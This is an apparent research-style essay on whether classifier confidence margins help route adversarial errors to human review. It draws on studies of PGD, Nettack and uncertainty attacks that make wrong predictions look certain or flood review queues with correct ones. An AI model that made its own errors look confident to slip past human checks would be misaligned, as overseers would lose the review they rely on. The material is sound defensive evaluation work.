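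To counter the fall, they added a term to the training objective that rewards a larger average distance, along with a penalty that limits how much each layer can stretch its input. For one CIFAR-10 network, these changes raised the estimated average distance from 0.17 to 0.54. Accuracy under an attack of Euclidean size 0.4 rose from 10% to 36%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 54% to 50%.

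The average distance did not always predict robust accuracy. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network with ordinary training had an estimated average distance of 1.01 and an accuracy of 88% under an attack of size 2. With only the penalty on stretching, the average distance rose to 1.34, but accuracy under the same attack fell to 27%.

The figures for the ordinary network are hard to reconcile. If 88% of the images were more than 2 away from the boundary, the average distance would be at least 1.75. Either the attack missed many adversarial examples or the estimated distances were much too short. Both are plausible, because an attack can only overstate robustness, while dividing a margin by an estimated rate of change, as was done here, tends to underestimate the distance.

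### Which comparisons between models are sound

A larger logit margin is not evidence that one network is more robust than another. Ngnawé and colleagues tested several networks, including two ResNet-18s with different adversarial training. In the first, flagging images with a logit margin below 1.20 caught 95% of the vulnerable ones. In the second, the threshold had to be 11.04. An image with a margin of 5 would therefore pass in the first network but be flagged in the second. The second network was also less robust, with a robust accuracy of 37% against 51% for the first.

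Converting the scores to probabilities gives every network's margins the same range. If two networks are well calibrated on similar data, their probability margins can be compared as rough indications of how often predictions on clean inputs are wrong. Even then, the margins don't measure how far the input is from the decision boundary, and so how much an attacker would have to change it.

Comparing the robustness of networks requires converting the margin into an amount of change in the input. Certified radii do this if they use the same measure of size, although a network may have a smaller radius only because its bound is looser. Another option is to find how large an attack must be before the true-class margin reaches zero. Miller and colleagues did this by counting changed links, and their counts are comparable even if the networks' logits are on different scales. An attack gives only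 an upper bound on the smallest change needed, so the comparison is fair only if the attack is about equally effective against each network.

Within a single network, margins can rank inputs by vulnerability once someone has checked the ranking against attacks on a sample. They can also show how far an attack has moved an input's scores, since the network's scale doesn't change unless someone retrains it.

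Wu and colleagues' defence on citation networks involves retraining the network, so the size of the remaining negative margins is hard to interpret. If those margins were closer to zero with the defence, the attack might have done less damage, or the retrained network might just have given less extreme probabilities in general.

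## The argument that larger margins help human review

Wu and colleagues expected the errors that remained after the defence on citation networks to fool fewer users, because the model made them with lower confidence and "manual checks are generally involved in predictions with low confidence". They did not test this, as their experiments ended at the model's output and involved no human reviewers.

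The remark is short, but it makes a reasonable argument if one adds what it takes for granted:

1. When a prediction stays wrong, a defence that raises its true-class margin lowers its top-two margin.
2. The deployed system sends outputs with low top-two margins to people.
3. The queue stays within what those people can handle.
4. The reviewers correct more errors than they add.
5. The attacker cannot make the wrong predictions look confident again.

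If all five premises are true and two defences are equally accurate, the one with the higher true-class margins leaves fewer errors that somebody acts on. Arithmetic can largely settle the first three premises, but only experiments with real reviewers and determined attackers can settle the last two.

### When an error looks less certain

With two classes, a higher true-class margin always makes an error look less certain. This is not always true with more classes, as the earlier three-class example shows.

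The failure is less likely for severe errors. Suppose a wrong prediction has a true-class margin of $-a$ in probabilities. The winning class leads the correct one by $a$, so its own probability is at least $a$, and the runner-up can have at most the rest. Together with the upper limit derived earlier, this gives

$$2a - 1 \;\le\; m_{\text{top}} \;\le\; a$$

An error with a true-class margin of −0.95 has a top-two margin of at least 0.90. Any defence that raises the true-class margin above −0.90 must lower the top-two margin. For an error with a true-class margin of −0.45, the lower limit doesn't help because the top-two margin could already be zero.

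Both limits also apply to averages. Without the defence, the errors that Nettack caused on Cora-ML had an average true-class margin of −0.86 or lower, so their top-two margins averaged at least 0.72. With the defence, the average true-class margin of the remaining errors was between −0.43 and −0.90. If that average was above −0.72, the remaining errors looked less certain on average, as Wu and colleagues inferred, but if it was close to −0.90, they may not have.

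Even if the top-two margin does fall, the prediction goes to human review only if the margin drops below the review threshold. A system that reviews predictions with margins below 0.50 would accept an error whether its margin was 0.70 or 0.99.

### Which outputs go to people

Whether anyone checks uncertain outputs depends on the workflow rather than the model. Two companies might run the same network, with human reviewers at only one of them. Even those reviewers may not receive the least certain outputs.

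For example, *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of choosing which comments content moderators review. The first, which is widely used, selects the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The second selects those with the highest uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic. Uncertainty is highest at $p = 0.5$, and ranking by it gives the same order as ranking by the smallest margin.

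When comments are ranked by toxicity, a larger margin can make review less likely. Suppose the network wrongly labels a harmless comment as toxic with a probability of 0.95, and a defence lowers this to 0.55. The label is still wrong, but the true-class margin has risen from −0.90 to −0.10. The comment moves towards the front of a queue ordered by uncertainty, but in a queue ordered by toxicity it drops behind every comment that scores above 0.55. For the opposite error, suppose an attacker has disguised a toxic comment so that it scores 0.05, and a defence raises the score to 0.45. This comment moves up in both queues, although in the toxicity queue it still comes after every comment the network labels toxic.

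Kivlichan and colleagues trained their classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and also tested them on about a million comments from news sites. They measured review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the classifier had got wrong. Ranking comments by uncertainty instead of toxicity raised it by more than 30 percentage points in the best cases. The advantage shrank as moderators reviewed a larger share of the comments, and when the share was high, ranking by toxicity became more efficient. This happened at a smaller share on the news comments, where toxicity was rarer. The moderators were simulated and always right, and nobody altered the comments to fool the classifiers.

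A team may also have good reasons to skip the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies language models' answers, some of which are much easier to repair than others. It compares ranking answers by estimated risk of error alone with ranking them by that risk multiplied by ease of repair and by impact. Half of the 720 answers were wrong, and only a fifth of all the answers could be reviewed. Both rankings left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, the minimum possible at that limit. But after repairs, 88% of the originally wrong answers were still wrong under the risk ranking, compared with 72% under the combined ranking. The errors were mostly planted and the repairs followed fixed rules, so the result shows that review order can affect how many errors get fixed, but doesn't measure what human reviewers would achieve.

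### Two defences and a limited queue

In this invented example, an attacker alters 100 of 1,000 inputs. With either of two defences, 90 of these get the wrong label. For simplicity, every other prediction is right, so accuracy is 91% with both defences, and the ten altered inputs with correct labels never go to review.

Under defence A, all 90 errors stay above the review threshold and 45 clean inputs fall below it. Under defence B, 60 of the 90 errors and 135 clean inputs fall below it. The reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see and do not change correct answers.

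| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors above the threshold | 90 | 30 |
| Errors in the queue | 0 | 60 |
| Clean inputs in the queue | 45 | 135 |
| Total queue | 45 | 195 |
| Errors left if people review the whole queue | 90 | 42 |
| Errors left with 100 reviews, drawn at random | 90 | 65 |

With enough reviewers, the argument works well because B leaves less than half as many errors as A, even though their accuracy is the same. But B also needs more than four times as many reviews. If people can check only 100 outputs and draw them at random from B's queue, they see about 31 of the 60 errors and correct about 25. B still leaves fewer errors than A, but its advantage falls from 48 errors to about 25.

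The number of errors left then depends heavily on the order of the queue. If the reviewers start with the smallest margins and these belong to the attacked inputs, they reach all 60 errors and 42 remain, as before. If all 135 clean inputs have smaller margins than the errors, the reviewers run out of time before they reach any errors, and 90 remain, the same as under A.

Limited review time can also reverse the comparison. Suppose 75 of A's outputs had fallen below the threshold, 30 of them errors, and people had time for exactly 75 reviews. They would correct 24 of A's errors and leave 66. If they reviewed a random 75 of the 195 outputs in B's queue, they would see about 23 errors, correct about 18 and leave 72. B does worse here, even though it puts twice as many errors below the threshold, because errors make up only 31% of its queue, compared with 40% of A's.

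One attacked input in ten is also a very high rate. If it were one in a hundred and the other proportions stayed the same, B's queue would contain six errors and about 149 clean inputs. Reviewers would look at about 26 outputs for each error they saw, compared with just over three in the original case. An attacker who knew about the queue could also fill it with harmless inputs that have low margins. Adding 300 of these in the original case would lengthen B's queue to 495, and a random 100 from the queue would include only about 12 of the 60 errors.

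Research on systems that choose between their own answer and a person's has often ignored how many cases people can review. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) calls this a blind spot of such methods, which tend to send every case to whoever is expected to be most accurate. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each person receives in each batch, such as a working day, because a workload that is balanced over a month can still be too much on some days. With 1,000 inputs a day and no attacks, B would send about 150 to review. A team that can check 160 a day would keep up until the day of the attack, when 195 arrive.

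A backlog also changes which outputs are worth reviewing. Chow's rule assigns the same cost $d$ to every review, whereas in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) the cost of consulting a person depends on the current state of the queue. If a backlog doubled $d$ from 0.2 to 0.4, the confidence threshold under Chow's rule would fall from 0.80 to 0.60. If a defence had lowered the model's confidence in an error to 0.70, that error would be reviewed under the original threshold but not under the lower one.

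The reviewers' success rate may not stay fixed either. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who is less likely to miss an error the longer the check takes, while every extra minute keeps other tasks waiting. In simplified form, the cost of spending time $r$ on one output is

$$\theta r + C e^{-kr}$$

where $\theta$ is the waiting cost of a minute, $C$ the expected cost of an error before review, and $k$ how quickly checking finds errors. The cheapest choice of $r$ makes the chance of missing an error, $e^{-kr}$, equal to $\theta/(Ck)$. If congestion doubles $\theta$, the reviewer should hurry and accept twice the chance of a miss. In the example, 40% instead of 20% would then escape, and B would leave 54 errors rather than 42 even if people got through the entire queue.

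### Why higher margins have opposite effects on right and wrong predictions

According to this argument, raising margins makes correct predictions more confident and sends errors to human review.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) place all predictions on one line. A prediction's position is the classifier's confidence if it is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong, with confidence rescaled so that zero means complete uncertainty. With a threshold of $\tau$, predictions between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ go to review. The system accepts the right predictions above $\tau$ and the wrong ones below $-\tau$.

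Raising a margin moves a prediction to the right along this line. With a threshold of 0.6, an error that moves from −0.8 to −0.5 enters the review zone, and a correct prediction that moves from 0.4 to 0.7 leaves it. Softening the outputs instead pulls predictions towards zero from both sides, which sends more errors to review but also more correct predictions.

If a defence increases every prediction's margin, which is positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones, and the system always reviews the same number of the least certain outputs, it can't accept more wrong predictions than before. The certainty threshold for acceptance may have to change to keep the number of reviews fixed. If the threshold rises or stays the same, any wrong prediction still above it was at least as certain before the defence, so the system was already accepting it. If the threshold falls, the system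 still accepts every correct prediction it accepted before, and because the total number accepted is fixed, there is no room for additional errors.

This is the strongest case for the argument. It holds however much the margins rise, as long as they don't fall on either clean or attacked inputs. In the example above, switching from A to B brings 60 errors into the review zone but also adds 90 clean inputs, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

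The line used by Jones and colleagues also avoids the problem with three or more classes, because a wrong prediction's position on it depends on the confidence in the predicted class, not on that class's lead over the correct one. Averaging these positions over the remaining errors would have shown directly whether the defence on citation networks made those errors less confident.

Their experiments also show how review can fail when a classifier makes most of its errors with high confidence. They divided five data sets into groups, in some of which the classifier was likely to be wrong because a misleading cue pointed to the other label. In one task, recognising hair colour in photographs, the classifier had learned to rely partly on gender. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the accepted predictions became less accurate as the system declined more cases. Many of this group's errors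 were made with such high confidence that the system accepted them and sent correct predictions to review instead. In a task using pairs of sentences, declining half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

Nobody attacked these inputs, but attacked inputs could easily form such a group. If an attack causes high-confidence errors, a stricter threshold will mostly send clean inputs to review.

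### What to report beside accuracy

A study that wants to support the argument should report the number of wrong predictions accepted at a fixed review load. If the classifier makes $W$ errors and a team can review $K$ outputs, this number is

$$E(K) = W - R(K)$$

where $R(K)$ is the number of errors among the $K$ outputs that the system would send to review first. The measure depends on both accuracy and the order of the queue, so a defence can improve it by making fewer errors or by making its errors easier to pick out.

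Comparing networks at the same review load, rather than the same threshold, keeps a change of scale from looking like an improvement. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that only the order of the scores matters when capacity is fixed. Suppose A and B were the same two-class network, except that B's logits were divided by some constant. Raising A's threshold until 195 outputs fell below it would then catch the same 60 errors that B's reviews catch. B's apparent advantage would come entirely from its 150 extra reviews, and at any equal load the two would leave the same number of errors uncaught.

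*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) uses the term generalized risk for the share of all inputs that the system both gets wrong and accepts, which is $E(K)$ divided by the number of inputs. Selective error is $E(K)$ divided by the number of accepted predictions. A system that accepts 100 of 1,000 predictions, five of them wrong, has a selective error of 5%. Another that accepts 900, with 36 wrong, has a selective error of 4%, although people would act on about seven times as many errors. Systems with equal loads accept the same number of predictions, so the two measures rank them the same way.

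Traub and colleagues average generalized risk over all thresholds to obtain AUGRC, which Kuboyama used to compare margin, confidence and entropy. AUGRC is useful for comparing methods in general, but a team that can check only 5% of its cases learns more from $E(K)$ at 5%.

Kivlichan and colleagues express the same idea as the accuracy of the classifier and its reviewers together. If people review a share $\alpha$ of the outputs and never make mistakes, then

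$$\text{combined accuracy} = \text{accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency}$$

For B with 100 random reviews, this is $0.91 + 0.10 \times 0.31 = 0.94$. If reviewers correct only 80% of the errors they see, the second term shrinks by a fifth.

The test set has to contain clean and attacked inputs in stated proportions, since they compete for the same reviewers. Wu and colleagues published margins for 40 targets, but their version of Cora-ML has 2,708 papers, 80% of them unlabeled. At an accuracy of 80.7%, the defended network would misclassify about 420 of the unlabeled papers without any attack. A reviewer who started with the smallest margins would have to work through many of these ordinary errors, along with correct but uncertain predictions. The reviewer would notice an attacked paper only if its margin was small compared with the margins of these other papers.

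Miller and colleagues in 2023 counted the changes an attacker needs to make a margin negative. This count does not help either, because it does not measure how confident the classifier is in the wrong answer.

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) came close to fixing the review load when they evaluated a defence designed for rejection. Their method trains a network to become less certain as an attacked image moves away from the original, until all classes have equal probability at the edge of the attack budget. Ordinary adversarial training instead teaches the network the correct label for attacked images. They set each network's threshold so that it rejected at most 1% of the clean images it classified correctly, then measured the error rate among the inputs it accepted.

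On photographs of house numbers, the error rate under the kind of attack used in training was 39% with their method and 56% with comparable adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their method had the higher error rate, at 68% compared with 63%. The loss in performance on clean images was roughly the same for both networks in each pair, so neither could have achieved a lower error rate simply by rejecting more clean images. But the threshold did not fix how many misclassified or attacked images were sent to review, so the total number of reviews could still differ.

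Wrong predictions accepted at a fixed load covers only the errors that nobody sees. What happens to the others depends on the reviewers, and Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes recording four outcomes: errors that a reviewer corrects, errors that a reviewer accepts, right outputs that a reviewer changes unnecessarily, and ambiguous cases passed on to someone else. If reviewers correct a share $c$ of the errors they see and spoil a share $h$ of the right outputs, the number of errors left is

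$$W - c\,R(K) + h\,(K - R(K))$$

Spoiled outputs matter most when attacks are rare, because nearly every output in the queue is then correct. In the example with one attacked input in a hundred, B's reviewers would fix about five more errors than A's but would also check 99 more correct outputs. B would lose its advantage if its reviewers spoiled more than about 5% of the correct outputs they checked.

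## Whether attacked predictions look uncertain

The case for human review depends on the assumption that an attack leaves a wrong prediction looking uncertain. The study that presented this case contains a counterexample. After an attack, the undefended network of Wu and colleagues gave a Cora-ML paper the wrong topic with a confidence of 0.998, too high for any workable threshold to send the prediction to a person. Before the attack, the paper had the highest score for its true class of all the papers that the network classified correctly.

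The averages are stronger evidence than one node chosen for being extreme, and they show the same pattern. The 39 errors that Nettack caused in the main test on Cora-ML, again without a defence, had an average true-class margin of −0.86 or lower, so their average confidence was at least 0.86. At most 28% of them could have had confidence below 0.50, since a larger share would pull the average below 0.86. A review threshold of 0.50 would therefore have missed at least 72% of the errors.

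Some defences do make errors look less certain. How much they help depends largely on what the attacker is trying to achieve.

### Where an attack stops

If an attacker changes an image just enough to flip the predicted label, the changed image lies close to the decision boundary and its top-two margin is near zero. An attacker who is allowed larger changes can push the image further past the boundary, so that the wrong label wins by a larger margin.

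The linear classifier from the discussion of boundary distance shows the difference. Its score gap for one input was 10, and the boundary was 2 away, so the gap can shrink by 5 per unit of distance. If the gap is a difference between two logits, attacks of increasing size in the worst direction have these effects:

| Size of the attack | Logit gap in favour of the correct class | Prediction | Confidence |
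|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Right | Above 0.999 |
| 1.9 | 0.5 | Right | 0.62 |
| 2.1 | −0.5 | Wrong | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | −2.5 | Wrong | 0.92 |
| 3 | −5 | Wrong | 0.993 |

An attack of size 2.1 leaves an obvious doubt, and one of size 3 leaves almost none.

The same reasoning gives a limit for any classifier. Suppose that an input has a true-class margin of $m$ in logits, and that the gap between two classes can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. After an attack of size $\epsilon$, a wrong class can lead the correct one by at most

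$$L\epsilon - m$$

which is $5 \times 3 - 10 = 5$ in the last row of the table. The top-two margin of a wrong prediction can't exceed the winner's lead over the correct class, so this limits the top-two margin too. If the scores change slowly, an attacker with a small budget can't produce a very confident error. With a larger budget, the limit rises and the protection fades.

Attacks on graphs can't stop exactly at the boundary, because adding a single link may move the node well past it. If the label flips before the budget runs out, Nettack also uses the remaining changes to increase the wrong class's lead, so a confidence of 0.998 is expected.

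*Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, by Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, compares two image attacks on 71 adversarially trained networks and on ordinary networks with the same architectures. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient of the loss in many small steps within the attack budget, and keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed. The Squares attack makes random changes and stops as soon as the label changes.

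They measured how well confidence separated attacked errors from correct predictions on clean images, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct clean prediction, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every attacked error has lower confidence than every correct clean prediction, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the errors tend to have higher confidence.

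| Networks | AUROC under PGD | AUROC under Squares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-100 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

For ordinary networks, confidence was nearly useless for spotting wrong predictions under PGD but worked fairly well under Squares. The contrast was much sharper in one of these networks, where the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones was 0.83 under Squares and 0.09 under PGD. An AUROC of 0.09 means that in 91% of pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, the wrong one was more confident, so a team that reviewed the least confident predictions first would have tended to reach the errors last.

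Grabinski and colleagues instead suspect that adversarially trained networks overfit to attacks like those used in training, which are mostly gradient-based, and so lose their advantage against Squares. But the adversarially trained networks did as well against Squares as against PGD. The gap closed because the ordinary networks did better against Squares than against PGD, which is easier to explain by Squares stopping at the boundary. Squares also differs from PGD in not using gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. Testing a version of PGD that stops at the first flip would help settle the question.

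### What adversarial training does to confidence

Adversarial training penalises confident errors more heavily than uncertain ones. The usual loss, $-\ln p_y$, is 0.69 when the correct class has a probability of 0.50 and 4.6 when it has a probability of 0.01. During training, an attack searches for the allowed change to the input that makes this loss largest, and the network learns to reduce it.

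Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, turned this into a theorem. (They are a different group from the one that studied citation networks.) Let $\rho$ be the average loss over new inputs when the attacker always finds the worst allowed change. The share of inputs on which the attacker can reach a confidence of $p$ or more in a wrong class is then at most

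$$\frac{\rho}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

If a wrong class has probability $p$, the correct class has at most $1-p$, so the loss is at least $-\ln(1-p)$. The average loss is $\rho$ and no loss is negative, so losses that large can occur on at most the stated share of inputs. With $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is 72% for all errors, 22% for errors with at least 0.90 confidence, and 11% for errors with at least 0.99 confidence.

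Confident errors therefore have to be rarer than errors in general, but the limit on them falls slowly. Raising the confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 only halves it. In practice $\rho$ is also unknown, because an actual attack may miss the worst change and so underestimate $\rho$. The theorem gives a reason to expect lower confidence in errors, but experiments have to confirm this.

In their first experiment, Wu, Jang and colleagues took 300 test images from CIFAR-10 and tried to alter each one so that a network would misclassify it with a confidence of at least 0.90. They could change each pixel by up to 0.030 of the brightness range. They succeeded on 277 images against an ordinary network and on 26 against an adversarially trained one.

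Adversarial training helps some networks more than others, so it is hard to judge how useful a network's confidence will be just from knowing that it was adversarially trained. Grabinski and colleagues tested five such networks, which differ in several ways, including how they shrink the image between layers. Under PGD, the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones ranged from 0.64 to 0.98.

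Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, found a similar pattern in the top-two margin, which they call the confidence margin. Across a varied set of adversarially trained networks, the median margin was higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, on both clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, errors typically had tiny margins, while correct predictions had moderate ones. But when ordinary networks were attacked, their errors often had margins very close to 1, which could exceed the margins of correct predictions on clean images.

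The words "tiny" and "moderate" refer to an adjusted scale. To compare networks fairly, Bai and colleagues shifted and rescaled each set of logits to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before applying softmax. With ten classes, the highest possible logit is then 3, which occurs when the other nine are −1/3, so the top-two margin can't exceed about 0.73. The adjustment shows how the classes compare within each output, but a deployed network uses its original logits, and its errors could have much larger margins.

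They also put the pattern to use in a system that needs no human reviewer. It combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one that is more accurate on clean images. The ordinary network gives its chosen class a probability of 1, and the system takes a weighted average of the two outputs. If the robust network has a weight of $\alpha$, its choice prevails over a different choice by the ordinary network whenever its top-two margin exceeds

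$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With a weight of 0.75, for example, that margin is 0.33, and the ordinary network's output can override the robust network's below it. For both CIFAR collections, Bai and colleagues chose the weight so that 98.5% of the attacked images that the robust network classified correctly had margins above the cut-off. A further transformation of the robust network's logits widened the difference in margin between its correct and incorrect predictions.

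On CIFAR-100, the combination was 7.86 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the best single robust network, and lost only 0.87 points of robust accuracy against attacks adapted to it. This is good evidence that correct predictions keep a larger margin under attack than the errors a robust network makes on clean images. Human review depends instead on errors caused by an attack having smaller margins than correct predictions on clean images. The median margin of these errors is also smaller, but the median doesn't show how many of them a review threshold would miss because their margins are large.

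### Thresholds against an attacker who wants confidence

When a classifier can pass inputs to a person, an attack succeeds only if the prediction is both wrong and confident enough for the system to accept it. A test that uses an attack designed only to flip labels will therefore make the review rule look better than it is.

Wu, Jang and colleagues ran a more demanding test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that an adversarially trained network classified correctly. For each of the nine wrong classes, they used PGD to search for the allowed change that gave that class the highest confidence, with ten random starting points and 100 steps from each. They kept the most confident wrong prediction for each image and then applied a threshold.

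| Largest change per pixel | Images with a wrong prediction | Still accepted at a threshold of 0.90 | Still accepted at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |

The threshold of 0.90 stopped 80% of the errors at the smallest budget and 14% at the largest. It rejected between 10% and 13% of the correct predictions on clean images, so at the largest budget it was hardly better than rejecting a tenth of the predictions at random. The threshold of 0.99 stopped 54% of the errors at that budget but sent nearly a quarter of the correct predictions on clean images to review.

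The failure happened within the budget the network was trained against, also about 0.030. For an ordinary network, thresholds barely helped even at the smallest budget. PGD found a wrong prediction for 99.3% of the images, and for 98.9% it found one with a confidence of at least 0.99.

The two experiments on the adversarially trained network also gave different results. In the first, the search found a wrong prediction with a confidence of at least 0.90 for 26 of 300 images, or 8.7%. From this, Wu, Jang and colleagues calculated with 90% certainty that the true share was at most 18.7%. In the second, at the same budget and confidence, the share was 29.7%. Confident errors should have been easier to find in the first sample, because it was a random draw that probably included some images the network got wrong without any attack, while the second contained only correctly classified images.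 The first attack therefore probably missed many errors. The calculated limit allowed for the small number of images but not for a weak attack. Anyone who sets a review threshold from one attack's results also risks underestimating how many confident errors are possible.

Wu, Jang and colleagues suggest that it may be unreasonable to expect confident, correct predictions across such a large range of changes, some of which turn an image into near-noise. They propose training networks to give correct labels for inputs close to each image and low confidence for inputs farther away. Stutz and colleagues later trained networks in a similar way, with mixed results.

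### Confident errors and crowded queues

An attacker can attack a review rule either by making a wrong answer look certain, so that nobody checks it, or by making right answers look uncertain, so that reviewers waste time checking them. The second attack doesn't have to cause any errors.

In the linear example, filling the queue is the easier task. Suppose the system sends a prediction to a person when the logit gap is below 2, which is a confidence of 0.88. The original gap is 10, and it can shrink by 5 per unit of distance. An attacker can put the correct prediction in the queue with a change of size 1.6, flip the label with one of size 2, and get a wrong label accepted with one of size 2.4. For a threshold of $\tau$ on the logit gap, the first and last of these sizes are

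$$\frac{m - \tau}{L} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{m + \tau}{L}$$

Raising the threshold to 5 changes them to 1 and 3. A stricter rule therefore makes it harder for an attacker to get an error past the reviewers, but easier to overload them with predictions to check.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues review earlier attacks of both kinds in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*. Galil and El-Yaniv, for instance, raised a model's confidence in its wrong predictions and lowered its confidence in its right ones without changing the predicted labels, so a user would see nothing unusual in them. This attack requires knowing the correct labels, but raising or lowering uncertainty everywhere does not. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a hospital that orders further tests whenever a model is unsure about a patient. An attacker could overload the hospital by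 making the model unsure about every patient.

In their own study, Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks ranked by robust accuracy. Fifteen classify CIFAR-10 images and eight classify ImageNet images. They ran two attacks on 8,000 test images from each dataset. One raised the probability of the class the network already predicted, and the other pushed all the classes towards equal probability. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

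Ledda and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy rather than by margin, and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the attacks reached for each image. On CIFAR-10, where entropy can't exceed 2.30, the average difference ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 across 14 networks. A fifteenth network had a difference of only 0.15, but they mark that result as unreliable because the network's design obstructs gradient-based attacks. On ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91, the average difference ranged from 1.35 to 2.27. Leaving out the unreliable result, an attacker could move the average image's entropy across roughly 15% to 40% of the scale, depending on the network.

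The classification tests included no ordinary networks for comparison. In a separate test, where networks labelled every pixel of a photograph, the average difference was 2.64 for an ordinary network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, on a scale with a maximum of 3.04. The two networks also had different architectures, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

Ledda and colleagues explain the protection with a two-class model. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class A with probability $z$, and that an attacker can shift the network's probability by $\beta$. The output that minimises the loss under attack is then

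$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network should give class A a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.90. Adversarial training therefore produces networks that are less confident than their accuracy justifies, so an attacker has to raise their confidence by more to make them look certain.

On clean images, accuracy exceeded average confidence in 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, by 9 to 39 percentage points. After the attack that raised confidence, average confidence exceeded accuracy in only five of the 15, by at most 6 points. Overconfidence was more common and larger among the ImageNet networks, affecting four of the eight by 12 to 28 points.

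This low confidence creates extra work for human reviewers. The network with the 39-point gap was right on 86% of clean images, which puts its average confidence at about 47%. A threshold of 0.80 would send a large share of its predictions to people, most of them correct. Lowering the threshold to suit the network would remove part of the protection, because an attacker would not have to raise the confidence as far.

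Calibration after an attack on every image is also a poor test of a review rule. A real attacker will probably alter only a few inputs, and the rule depends on how uncertain these look compared with the unaltered ones. Another of their experiments comes closer to this situation. It mixed 8,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images with 800 images of objects from classes the networks had never seen. Any label the networks give these objects is wrong, so a person should review them. Without an attack, the AUROC for separating the two groups by entropy was between 0.82 and 0.84 for all six networks tested. When the attacker altered only the unfamiliar images, to make the predictions for them look certain, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five networks and to 0.35 for the sixth.

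That sixth network had a robust accuracy of 64%, in the middle of the ranking, but its uncertainty was the easiest to manipulate. A network with a robust accuracy of only 52% had the smallest difference in entropy among the reliable results. Robust accuracy measures how often an attacker can't flip the label, so it is an unreliable guide to whether an attacker can manipulate a review rule.

In four of the CIFAR-10 networks, the attack that lowered certainty left some images at a low entropy of about 0.1 and moved others to about 1.6, the entropy of five equally likely classes. Almost any review threshold would send the second group to human review. Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training limits how far an attack can raise uncertainty, because with two classes uncertainty is highest at the decision boundary, and a robust network keeps attacked inputs from reaching it. But a prediction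 goes to a reviewer once its certainty falls below the review threshold, which can happen well before the input reaches the boundary.

### Good ranking and a poor catch rate

Much of the favourable evidence consists of AUROCs, which describe how predictions rank across all confidence thresholds. A review rule uses a single threshold, which usually has to be low because people can check only a small share of the clean predictions. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that many attacked errors fall below that threshold.

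In this invented example, a classifier makes 1,000 clean predictions, which are all correct, and 100 errors under attack.

| Confidence | Clean predictions | Attacked errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.85 | 150 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 40 |

The 40 errors at 0.55 are less confident than every clean prediction. The 60 errors at 0.90 are less confident than 800 of the 1,000. The AUROC is therefore

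$$0.40 \times 1 + 0.60 \times 0.80 = 0.88$$

Suppose the team can check at most 5% of the clean predictions. A threshold of 0.70 flags exactly 50 clean predictions, which is 5%, along with the 40 least confident errors. The other 60 errors pass. To catch them too, the team would need a threshold above 0.90 and would have to check 200 clean predictions instead of 50.

Most clean predictions here are nearly certain, so an error at 0.90 ranks below most of them and raises the AUROC. But the threshold depends on the few least certain clean predictions, and the same error ranks well above those. In an extreme case, every error on an attacked input could rank just above the least certain 5% of clean predictions and below the other 95%. The AUROC would be 0.95, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms would catch none of these errors.

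In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models used as classifiers. On four of five systems, manipulated answers tended to have lower confidence than clean ones, and ranking answers by confidence separated the two with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90. But in a separate run on three systems, a threshold set for at most 5% false alarms missed 51% to 70% of the manipulated answers.

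Grabinski and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.92 for adversarially trained networks, but this figure also doesn't show how many attacked errors would be caught at a given false alarm rate. At a rate of 5%, it could be most of them or very few. A study meant to support human review should report the share caught at an alarm rate that a team could handle.

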